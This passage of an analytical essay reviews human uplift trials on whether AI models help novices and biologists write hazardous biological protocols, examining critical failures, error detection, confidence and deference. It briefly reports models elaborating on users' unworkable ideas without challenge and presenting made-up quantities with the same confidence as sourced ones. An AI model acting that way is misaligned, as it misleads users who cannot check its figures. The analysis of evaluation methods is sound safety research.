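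Running out of time can't explain much of OpenAI's results, because only two of its 100 participants failed to finish their tasks. Time is a more plausible factor in RAND's exercise, where cells with LLM B complained about the effort of getting and checking answers, although they had weeks to work. RAND's cells also wrote flawed plans without a chatbot. The internet-only plans averaged 3.52, near the level that the grading scale describes as significant flaws requiring substantial revision. Many flaws in the plans written with AI could therefore also have come from the people writing them.

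Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised both studies for reducing written answers to numbers. He pointed out that although none of RAND's plans was likely to succeed, they may have had importantly different reasons for failing, which a comparison of their content might have revealed. Mouton and colleagues concede much of this, noting that two plans could both score 4.00 on biology for very different reasons, and they recommend dividing the two broad criteria into finer ones. Some later trials by AI developers take a similar approach, counting the critical failures in each plan.

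Walsh also objected to OpenAI's scoring rule that participants who missed an early step got no points for later ones, because someone who got almost everything right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. This objection somewhat overstates the problem, because OpenAI applied the rule within each category of its rubric, not to the whole answer. The rule also has a reasonable basis, since failing a basic step would prevent success in the steps that depend on it.

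The rule makes the average benefit of repairing errors easier to see. In a simplified version, a section has ten steps and credit stops at the first wrong one. If the AI gets 5% of steps wrong and errors are independent, a novice who repairs none of them averages 7.6 points, and a novice who repairs half averages 8.7. If every correct step counted, the averages would be 9.5 and 9.75. The drawback is that a novice who misses an error in the second step gets no credit for any repairs in the eight steps after it.

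Walsh recommends looking for patterns in which steps participants got wrong and why. Studying error detection would also require finding out whether those errors came from the model. If most participants gave the wrong quantity in the same step, the model's output might have misled them, or the step might be difficult for anyone. Comparing the AI arm with the internet-only arm would help distinguish these explanations. To trace an individual error, researchers would have to find the step in the chat log and check the model's output. RAND and OpenAI both kept the records needed to attempt this.

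### How far the results apply

Walsh considered both headline conclusions too strong. RAND's publicity presented the exercise as evidence that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, but the cells only wrote plans. OpenAI described a mild uplift in creating a threat, although its participants only gathered information. OpenAI lists the gap between information and physical work as a limitation of its study.

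Walsh also argued that results need to hold across models and scenarios, and that RAND made comparison harder by not naming its models. He described OpenAI's experiment as covering a single scenario, which is questionable because its five tasks dealt with different processes and materials. Each task still had its own fixed rubric, however, whereas RAND's cells could choose how to pursue their goals. RAND's open-ended design resembles real planning more closely, but it makes errors harder to compare because two cells may never face the same decision. Mouton and colleagues suspect that differences between the members of their cells affected the scores much more than access to a model did.

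Both studies also tested models with limitations that later models may not have. OpenAI turned off GPT-4's web browsing and data-analysis tools for security reasons, so the model could not look up sources to check its answers. RAND used models available in the summer of 2023 and cautioned that future models might do better.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion about newer models in a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They held conversations with three models from 2024 and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance on a hazardous laboratory task. They also dispute the view that such work depends on practical know-how that words cannot convey. If they are right, novices would have had fewer errors to catch than in 2023. But the researchers asked the questions and judged the answers themselves, so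 the conversations can't show whether a novice would have asked the same questions or recognised a wrong answer among the right ones.

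## Developers' trials that count critical failures in written plans

Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published planning trials in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model and the safeguards it has chosen. For many of these trials, Anthropic reports critical failures as well as scores. A critical failure is an error that graders judge sufficient to make the whole plan fail. Reporting these errors partly addresses Walsh's complaint about reducing a plan to a single number.

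### How the trials work

Participants write a plan for a long biological procedure, usually over two to four days. One arm has only the internet, and the other also has Claude. Anthropic generally gives participants a version of the model without safeguards, which avoids most of the refusals that slowed RAND's cells. Expert graders, often from the consulting firm Deloitte, then score each plan against a rubric that lists the steps and details that earn points.

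Anthropic reports the average score in each arm and often the ratio between them, so a rise from 25% to 50% is an uplift of 2×. Its most detailed published rubric has 96 points and 18 "gates" for critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

A written plan can score highly and still contain a fatal error. Suppose a novice wants to measure how much tartrazine a soft drink contains. With an AI's help, she writes a thorough plan to remove the gas from the drink, prepare reference solutions of known strength, and compare how much light they and the drink absorb. But the plan sets the plate reader to red light. Tartrazine looks yellow because it absorbs blue light, and it absorbs almost no red, so every sample would give nearly the same reading as plain water.

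| Part of the plan | Points available | Points earned | Critical failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing supplies | 10 | 10 | No |
| Preparing reference solutions | 10 | 10 | No |
| Removing gas from the drink | 5 | 5 | No |
| Setting the plate reader | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Measuring the samples | 10 | 9 | No |
| Calculating the result | 10 | 10 | No |

A novice's plan could score 45 out of 50, or 90%, and be one that cannot work. Another novice's plan might score only 60% and still work, because whoever carried it out could fill in the missing details, such as where to buy the supplies, how to label the tubes and how often to repeat each measurement.

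### Trials with novices

For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card of February 2025, Anthropic ran one trial with outside participants from the company Sepal AI and another with its own employees. Participants had 12 hours over two days. In May 2025, Anthropic ran trials of Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with groups of 8 to 10 outside participants, who had up to two days. Anthropic calls the participants in these trials novices but doesn't describe their training in its accounts.

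| Model | Participants | Internet only | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside participants | 24% | 50% | About 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | About 2.1× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside participants | 25% | 42% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside participants | 25% | 63% | 2.53× |

None of these trials produced a convincing plan without critical failures. One employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%, but Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* (March 2025) reports that even the highest-scoring plan written with the model contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

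The employees probably knew Claude better than the outside participants, but the uplift was about the same in both groups. This suggests that familiarity with a model does little to help people catch its errors, though the evidence is weak because the groups may have differed in other ways.

The uplift figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in the table are not directly comparable, because Deloitte revised its rubric between the two cards. Under the new rubric, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53×. The Sonnet 4 result may be too low for the released model, because participants used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable.

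### Trials with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic also ran a harder trial, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. They were not novices, but the Claude Mythos Preview card notes that they had no expertise in biological weapons or defence. They may have understood laboratory work in general without knowing where this procedure goes wrong.

Anthropic compared three models in the Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025, then added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April. The table gives the results for participants who had access to a model.

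| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Uplift | Critical failures per plan, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | 40% | 1.32× | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 50% | 1.82× | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 67% | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 52% | Not stated | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | Not stated | Not stated | 4.3 |

Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. None produced a complete protocol. The best plan written with each model had two critical failures, and every other plan had at least four. Anthropic says the plans written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only arm, but its text doesn't give that arm's average number of failures. An anonymous wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6, but its figure for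 Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's, so its numbers may not be exact.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times by itself, as an agent with additional tools. These plans averaged 4.0 critical failures (range three to five). The biologists using the model averaged 4.3, so they did no better than the model working alone. If they had caught many of its errors and added few of their own, their average should have been well below 4.0.

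The agent's extra tools may have given it a better starting plan than the biologists received, and the difference between 4.0 and 4.3 could easily be due to chance. The biologists may also have repaired some errors and spoiled as many correct steps. The model alone passed 78% of the gates and the biologists with the model passed 76%, so the first bound described earlier shows only that the biologists spoiled at least 2% of what the model would have got right.

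Still, the result suggests that a biology PhD may not be enough to catch this model's remaining errors. A novice who copied one of the agent's plans without reading it would have had about four critical failures, roughly as many as the biologists had.

### Open-ended tasks

Other trials gave participants more freedom over their approach, so graders relied more on overall judgement than on a count of gates. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into an AI arm and an internet-only arm and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. The AI arm scored about twice as high as the internet-only arm, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

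In the Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a misuse scenario. Expert graders found technical gaps in even the highest-rated submissions by reading the plans, without anyone having to carry out the work. The participants had the same text but may have lacked the specialist knowledge or the time to find the gaps.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, also released with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5, with five teams. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, much like RAND's red cells. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the AI arm, but gives no scores or count of critical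 failures.

A third exercise in that card suggests that a capable model can sometimes make up for missing expertise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility.

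This result does not show that the generalists caught more errors. Mythos 5 may have made few errors on this task, or the language-model experts may have gotten better answers from it. Every team had the model, so the exercise does not measure uplift either. With only six teams, the outcome may also reflect differences between individuals.

### Trials by other developers

Few other developers have published comparable human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials*, a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, lists Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 but none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It omits OpenAI's 2024 study with GPT-4, so it probably covers only the companies' more recent models.

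In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi writes that Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes tests without giving many of the results. The blogger credits Anthropic with publishing far more but complains that it also withholds some results. Anthropic says it keeps some thresholds and results private because they are sensitive, and that it shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

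Most of the published evidence on critical failures in AI-assisted plans comes from one company's models, so it can't show whether other models' errors are easier or harder for users to detect.

### What a surviving critical failure shows

A critical failure in a finished plan shows that the participant did not fix an error, whoever made it. The plate reader's wrong setting, for example, could have reached the plan in several ways:

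- The AI recommended red light, and the novice missed the error.
- The AI recommended blue light, and the novice changed it to red because of a web page about another dye.
- The novice chose red light herself and asked the AI only how to prepare the samples.
- The novice realised that red light was wrong but could not find the right setting before the deadline.

Only the first is a missed AI error. Chat logs and drafts could show which of these happened, but Anthropic's cards give only totals, not the source of each failure.

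Some errors appear to begin with the user. In the trial of open-ended scenarios, graders noticed that Mythos Preview had elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Outside experts who tested Mythos 5 reported that it often detected flaws in a request but still carried it out instead of recommending that the user reconsider. A novice may take a detailed answer as confirmation that the original idea was sound.

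The cards also describe errors that a reader would struggle to notice. Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes, and it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, estimated them or made them up. Experts could tell which were which only by working out the quantities themselves, which a novice often cannot do.

Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, so a novice who asked twice could discover that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one.

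People may also overestimate the help they receive in unfamiliar fields. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most in the fields users knew least about. One of them cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. The same caution applies to the Mythos 5 teams, who estimated their own uplift but may not have seen what was wrong with their plans.

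A count of the failures left in a final plan also omits the errors that participants corrected. A plan with four failures could have come from a draft with five or a draft with fourteen, so a falling average does not show that participants caught more errors.

### Small samples and changing conditions

With 8 to 10 people in an arm, one unusually good or poor planner can noticeably change the average. Anthropic gives the scores in the Opus 4 trial as 63% ± 13% with the model and 25% ± 13% without it. If these are margins of error on the averages, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3× to 6.3× at the extremes of both. Both averages are unlikely to be off by the full margin in opposite directions, but the uplift figure of 2.53× is clearly a rough estimate.

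Participants in the expert trials also had different amounts of time, with two days for Opus 4, four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that this may explain some of the differences in results. It might be why plans written with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those written with Opus 4.5, although different participants could also account for this. The Opus 4.6 card also gives slightly different results for Opus 4.5 than the earlier card did, with a score of 61% instead of 67% and 5.6 failures instead of 5.8. Its account of the trial doesn't explain the change.

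Anthropic has an interest in the results of these trials because they help determine which safeguards its products need. It limits this conflict of interest by having Deloitte design and grade some of the trials and by setting some thresholds in advance. But Anthropic chooses which trials to run and what to publish. It also doesn't say in its published descriptions whether the graders knew which plans came from the AI arm.

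One of Anthropic's stated reasons for testing written plans despite these problems is that it wants to study long tasks with many steps. An answer to a single question is weak evidence of whether someone could complete a whole procedure. Benchmarks have also become a weaker alternative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area.

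Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are much weaker evidence than real work, which also depends on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. The need for skill and materials could make a plan harder to carry out than its score suggests. Persistence could make it easier, because someone with months to spare might find errors that a participant missed in two days. Anthropic has funded longer studies of laboratory skills, and it uses a probabilistic model to estimate what a trial result means outside the trial.

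### How the results entered safety decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing severe risks. Until early 2026, the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 5× or more would add significant risk and that 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable.

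The upper figure was impossible to reach in the Opus 4 trial. The internet-only arm scored 25%, so even perfect plans in the AI arm would have given only a 4× uplift. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative sign of significant risk. The largest possible difference between the arms was 75 points, so this was reachable only if it meant an average score of 80%, the threshold set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

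Anthropic kept the less strict ASL-2 safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Every participant's plan in the Opus 4 trial also had critical failures, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The uplift of 2.53× was below 2.8×, though close enough that the company could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities. Experts who questioned the model directly had also found substantially increased risk in some areas. Claude Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70×, stayed at ASL-2.

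This was a sensible way to treat the critical failures. They showed that participants had not produced a working plan in two days, but not how close they came. If a plan has one fatal error, a single piece of expert advice might fix it.

The expert trials helped Anthropic decide whether a model needed ASL-4 safeguards, which address the risk of a model substantially helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2×, or an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important warning sign. The results were 1.97× and 5.8 failures. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to trigger a warning. It said the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when turning a protocol into physical work.

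The step model from earlier shows why the old threshold was cautious. If the gates are independent and equally difficult, a plan that averages 4.5 failures out of 18 has a 0.6% chance of passing every gate. With an average of 1.8 failures, the chance is 15%. The change in threshold affected how Anthropic interpreted its next result, because Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but was far from the new one.

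In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for later models. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that ruling out ASL-4 was becoming harder.

A new version of the policy, adopted in February 2026, replaced these capability levels with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could cause far greater harm. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview met CB-1, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that the model did not meet CB-2, partly because neither the participants nor the model working alone had produced an open-ended scenario without critical shortcomings.

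Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell just short of CB-2, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The crop exercise was the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might meet the CB-2 threshold. As evidence against this, Anthropic cited the model's weak judgement and difficulty recovering from critical errors. It added that users still needed expertise to get the best scientific work from a model, and that performance fell quickly when they guided it poorly. Fable 5 therefore came with new filters that restrict access to advanced biological research.

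Later system cards rely partly on comparisons with these models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 offered only limited uplift to people who could not already develop such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concluded that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

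## Checking and confidence in computer-based biology tasks

Anthropic's planning trials show how many serious errors remained in participants' plans, but not how participants looked for them. The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues has more evidence on this. They asked 57 novices for provisional answers and confidence ratings during each task, and for written reflections afterwards. They also scored AI models working alone on many of the same questions, so the two bounds on error repair and false alarms can be applied to real data.

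### Tasks, models and time limits

The study used eight sets of tasks. The ten quiz-takers, whom the researchers classed as non-STEM, answered written questions from six of them, which included troubleshooting a failed experiment, interpreting figures and recalling published research. The 47 programmers worked on a set of coding tasks or a design exercise called Long-Form Virology. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for one question to 13 hours for the design exercise.

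Participants in the AI arm could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received about a third of all messages. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through the study, and 11% of participants used it. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and they did so in 37.5% of tasks.

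Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. They stopped when time ran out or when they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. Most participants who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. They therefore had little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues note, or to keep checking an answer that already looked good.

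### What the fourfold figure means

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only internet access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that, after statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5 times.

The two results agree if 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is how the paper labels the interval in one place. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. With the same 5% baseline, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. If accuracy had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached 21%. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, doesn't mention odds,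 so readers could easily read the figure as a ratio of accuracies.

The adjusted 17% is lower than most of the AI arm's published averages on individual task sets, so it is not a simple average and probably describes a typical question. Scores were low partly because of the question format. In three of the sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and the main score required the whole selection to be right. The experts and models who took these tests faced lists of 4 to 10 statements. Random guessing on a list of six has a 1 in 64 chance of getting the whole selection right.

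Novices still scored much higher with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test, the AI arm scored 0.277 and the internet-only arm 0.051. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 0.413 and 0.104. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The experts could search the internet but not use AI. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these tests. With equal time, the novices' lead might have been smaller.

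### Novices compared with the AI alone

Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. If novices started from the answers the models gave under test conditions, the two bounds show how much the novices must have spoiled (g) or repaired (d·f) those answers.

| Task set | AI alone | Novices with AI | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 | 0.253 | g ≥ 0.49 |
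| LAB-Bench | 0.605 | 0.422 | g ≥ 0.30 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.411 (average model) | 0.413 | Almost no information |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.211 (best model) | 0.278 | d·f ≥ 0.085 |

There are several reasons not to take the first row at face value. Read literally, it would mean that novices turned at least half of the AI's right answers on molecular biology into wrong ones, which would be a remarkably high rate of false alarms.

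One is the scoring, which can turn a small amount of misplaced doubt into many lost marks. Suppose a novice has the AI's correct selection from a list of six statements and wrongly changes the judgement on each statement 11% of the time. All six judgements stay correct only about half the time, so g for whole questions is about 0.5 even though the novice has left 89% of the individual judgements alone.

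Another is that novices may have received worse answers than the models gave in testing. The researchers gave each model the full question and its answer choices, but participants could ask whatever they liked. One participant on the molecular biology test asked a model for a procedure and then compared it with the choices. Another, working on Humanity's Last Exam, noticed that a model answered the same question differently with and without the answer choices.

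Participants also didn't know which model was best at a given test. The AI-only scores on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench appear to come from the best model, which the researchers could identify only after grading. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the comparison is with the average model instead, novices scored at least as high.

Zhang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that users did not get the strongest available contributions from the models. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also stresses in its summary that how people use a model matters as well as what it can do. Either explanation fits both poor questions and false alarms. To separate the two, the researchers would need to count how often participants saw a right answer from the AI and then submitted something else. They logged all messages sent to the models except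 Deep Research requests, but they do not report this count.

### The one exam on which novices beat the best model

On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very difficult questions from many fields, the AI arm did better than the best model. The second bound implies that novices corrected at least 8.5% of that model's errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured questions.

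The evidence for this is weak. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, with one participant on each. A score of 0.278 corresponds to five right answers out of 18. Four right answers would have lowered the score to 0.222 and the bound to 0.014.

A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They believe participants complied. If some did not, part of the apparent error repair may have come from reading the answers. On LAB-Bench, reading the answers would have raised the novices' scores and made the minimum for g too low.

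Novices could also beat a single model without judging any biology. If three models are each right on a different set of questions, choosing the answer that two of them share may work better than trusting the best model. This still counts as correcting the best model's errors, but the novice needs other models to compare and does not need to know why an answer is wrong. Novices also had the advantage of Deep Research, which could search the web, whereas the models took the written tests from a single prompt.

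### How participants tried to check

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its output. The figure comes from participants' written reflections, which another language model classified by the kinds of behaviour they described, without being told which arm they came from. Verification required an explicit statement that the writer had cross-checked something from a model before using it. A general remark that models can be wrong did not count.

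The figure includes anyone who described at least one check, so it doesn't show how many answers they checked, whether the check was any good, or whether it found a mistake. Participants may also have made checks they didn't mention, or claimed checks they didn't do.

The paper says that its percentages are based on 57 participants, but no whole number out of 57 gives 83.1%, while 64 out of 77 does. The other shares for the AI arm also fit a total of 77, and those for the internet-only arm fit 68. Each unit may be one person's work on one task set. In that case, the ten non-STEM participants, who worked on several sets under both conditions, would account for more than half of the 145 units, and the results would depend heavily on the habits of a few people.

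Participants seem to have done some of their checking with AI tools alone. Research without a language model, such as a web search or a textbook, appears in about 73% of the units in the AI arm, and verification appears in 83%, so at least one unit in ten includes verification but no outside research. Asking a second model is a reasonable check if the models make different mistakes, but it won't reveal an error that they share.

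Novices also had trouble when models disagreed. In 51.9% of the units, participants expressed doubt about which AI answer to trust. One participant described getting opposite answers from two models about whether a liquid was suitable for a procedure. The participant took this as a warning against relying on a single response and looked for outside evidence. As with Mythos 5's inconsistent estimates, the disagreement did not show which answer was wrong, so correcting the error still required some knowledge of biology or a source the participant could understand.

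Finding such a source was difficult for novices. A participant in the internet-only arm of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test complained that the available resources were far too complex to understand, and that arm answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. A novice with AI would use the same web pages to check an answer. Checking a specific claim is easier than finding an answer, so the checks may be more reliable than the searches. But a novice who misreads a paper may well reject a correct answer, so novices who often try to verify answers could also have a high rate of false alarms.

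Long-Form Virology gives a little evidence on what happens when novices have a good source. Participants in both arms received the key research paper for the task. The AI arm averaged 0.534 and the internet-only arm 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the AI had less to add because participants who were given the paper no longer had to find the relevant literature. One person in the AI arm reported checking every numerical detail against the original record, but still valued the model for organising data and drafting steps.

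Another possibility is that some participants followed the AI where the paper would have served them better. The AI arm scored higher on one of the six parts and lower on three. Its performance on this task declined slightly over time, although it improved on most other sets. But only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers don't trace any of the lost marks to an AI error.

### Who detected the errors

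Two of the study's results sound like direct measurements of error detection but are not.

After each task, participants named the most useful kind of help the AI had given. They most often named conceptual explanations (35% of responses), followed by finding information (25%). Error detection accounted for 12%. Because the question was about help from the AI, "error detection" most likely means that the AI found mistakes in the participant's work. This figure doesn't measure how often participants found the AI's mistakes.

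The other result concerns "major error correction", which Zhang and colleagues define in their appendix as a participant identifying and correcting a flaw that would materially change the outcome. They estimate that it was 37.2 percentage points more common in responses from the AI arm, and suggest that it may explain more of the benefit of AI than explanations or information do. However, the flaw can come from any source, not only an AI answer. They applied the same code to the internet-only arm, whose participants had no AI answers to correct.

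In the dye exercise, for example, all of these would count as a major error correction:

- The AI prescribes 10 millilitres of stock, and the novice works out that it should be 1.
- The novice writes 10 millilitres, the AI points out the mistake, and the novice changes it.
- The novice writes 10 millilitres and notices the mistake without help.

Novices in the AI arm may have corrected the AI's mistakes, or the AI may have caught theirs. Only the first is detection of an AI error. If the second was common, the AI arm would have more corrections because the AI was good at checking the novices' work.

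The size of the effect is doubtful too. The 95% interval is 5.6 to 66.5 points. In the unadjusted counts, 16.9% of units in the AI arm contained at least one major error correction, compared with 10.3% in the internet-only arm. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these counts to compare the arms, because they don't account for who did which questions. Even so, a rise of 37 points across all responses is hard to reconcile with a behaviour that appeared in only a sixth of the AI arm's units.

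Other estimates from the same analysis have similar problems. For example, feelings of being overwhelmed rose by 39.5 points with AI in the adjusted results but fell from 20.6% to 10.4% in the simple counts. The researchers also say they kept only questions with at least five contributors, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. The written sets had one or two participants per question, and the two longer sets had fewer than eight tasks or parts, so these rules, taken literally, would exclude every set. The researchers may have used "question" differently in the analysis, but until that is clear, the 37.2-point estimate is weak evidence about error correction of any kind.

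### Confidence did not reveal the errors

A novice who can't check every answer might check only the doubtful ones. This works only if confidence is lower when the AI is wrong. When confidence is well calibrated, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Participants in both arms were far too confident. When they reported 100% confidence, those with AI scored about 0.45 on average and those with only the internet scored about 0.35. The AI arm reported higher confidence at every checkpoint, with final ratings clustered between 90 and 100, and rated the tasks as easier. Since the AI arm's average scores were below one half on most sets, many of its wrong answers must have come with high confidence. Anyone who rechecked only when unsure would have missed those errors.

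A sense of progress can be misleading. On one coding task, nobody in either arm scored any points, yet a participant in the AI arm wrote that they had not felt particularly stuck and that they had used the model to explain concepts, test their ideas and check their work.

Zhang and colleagues report that the AI arm was nevertheless better calibrated, because its scores were higher at the same stated confidence whenever confidence exceeded 40%. Its members were not necessarily better at recognising errors. Suppose everyone in both arms claimed to be certain of every answer, and the AI arm was right 45% of the time and the internet-only arm 35%. The AI arm would be better calibrated because it had more right answers, even though nobody had distinguished a right answer from a wrong one. It would be more useful to compare participants' confidence when the AI had misled them with their confidence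 when it had been right.

### Why deference went with better scores

The paper describes participants with AI as highly deferential, and their writing style supports this. Their responses were longer and slightly less clear than those of the internet-only arm, and were more likely to contain step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues infer that many of the responses included model-generated text. Participants had asked a model directly for an answer in 80.5% of the units.

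Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that greater deference was associated with better performance. They give no figure for the strength of the association, and the behaviours listed in their appendix include no single measure of deference. The finding is still plausible, because the models were more capable than the novices.

The AI alone scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, so a novice who copied all of its answers would score 49%. A novice who rejected 30% of the answers at random, and replaced 10% of the rejected wrong answers with correct ones, would score 36%. Among such novices, those who deferred most would score highest even if none of them could recognise an AI error.

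Under these assumptions, the novice would have to reject wrong answers almost ten times as often as right ones for rejection to improve their score. Rejecting a right answer always loses the mark, while rejecting a wrong one usually gains nothing because the novice's replacement is also wrong. Someone who could find the right answer half the time would need to reject wrong answers only about twice as often as right ones.

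The association could also have other causes. Participants may have deferred more on easy questions, where all the models agreed and were usually right. Those experienced with language models may have asked better questions and had better reasons to accept the answers. The researchers did not assign anyone to defer or be sceptical, so the result can't show that telling novices to trust the AI would raise their scores.

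It also applies only to tests in which each question is independent and copying a model's correct answer is enough to earn the mark, unlike the 20-step plans discussed earlier.

### Criticism of the study

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI models, argues that the study's claims go further than its evidence. The blogger notes that 17% accuracy is still low, that the sample was small and mixed, and that the tasks were all done on computers. Scale AI presents the computer-only design as a deliberate precaution, since the study involved no biological materials. The low accuracy is a fair point against the headline, although the strict scoring of the multi-select tests makes 17% look worse than it is.

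The blogger also disputes the study's conclusion about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with refusals in 89.6% of the AI arm's units and took this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder users. The blogger replies that only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger refusals, so easy access to the other material is unsurprising. The low rate of reported refusals is useful for studying error detection, because it means refusals are unlikely to explain most of the gap between the novices and the AI alone. The blogger thinks the paper's most useful idea is that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals. This would work only if users didn't notice that the answers were misleading.

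One of the blogger's proposals is to have the same person attempt each question first with the internet and then with AI. This would improve the evidence on deference because the study lacks participants' own answers to the questions they did with AI. Researchers could then count how often participants changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, after using AI. However, participants could also learn about the question during the first attempt, which would make the effect of the AI harder to isolate.

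The post attributes the stronger effect here than in earlier studies more to generous time limits than to better models. Time probably helped, since the AI arm's scores rose between checkpoints on most task sets while the internet-only arm's changed little. But RAND gave its teams seven weeks in 2023 and found no significant benefit from AI, so long hours alone can't explain the difference. The newer models and the different kind of task are at least as likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues tested mostly questions with fixed answers, which a model can supply in full, whereas RAND's teams had to combine many separate answers into a plan.

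## What happens when novices carry out AI guidance in a laboratory

Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got no feedback when they submitted a wrong answer. In a laboratory, mistakes have physical effects, such as dead cells, a measurement that misses its target, or a DNA sequence that differs from the design. Novices can therefore notice an AI error during an experiment even if they missed it when reading the guidance. But they can also carry out correct guidance badly, so a failed experiment doesn't prove that the AI was wrong.

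### What a failed experiment reveals

Suppose a novice follows an AI's instructions for growing cells and finds most of them dead two days later. The AI may have recommended the wrong liquid, or she may have let bacteria into the dish, handled the cells roughly or left them too long without nutrients. The dead cells may look much the same in each case.

Measurements help narrow down the cause, as repeated samples can in the dye exercise. DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the units in a DNA molecule, shows where a product differs from its design, but the novice still has to work out whether the difference comes from a wrong ingredient, a chance mutation or a mislabelled tube. Sequencing can't reveal a fault in the design itself, because if an AI designs a molecule wrongly and the novice builds it as designed, the sequence will match the design.

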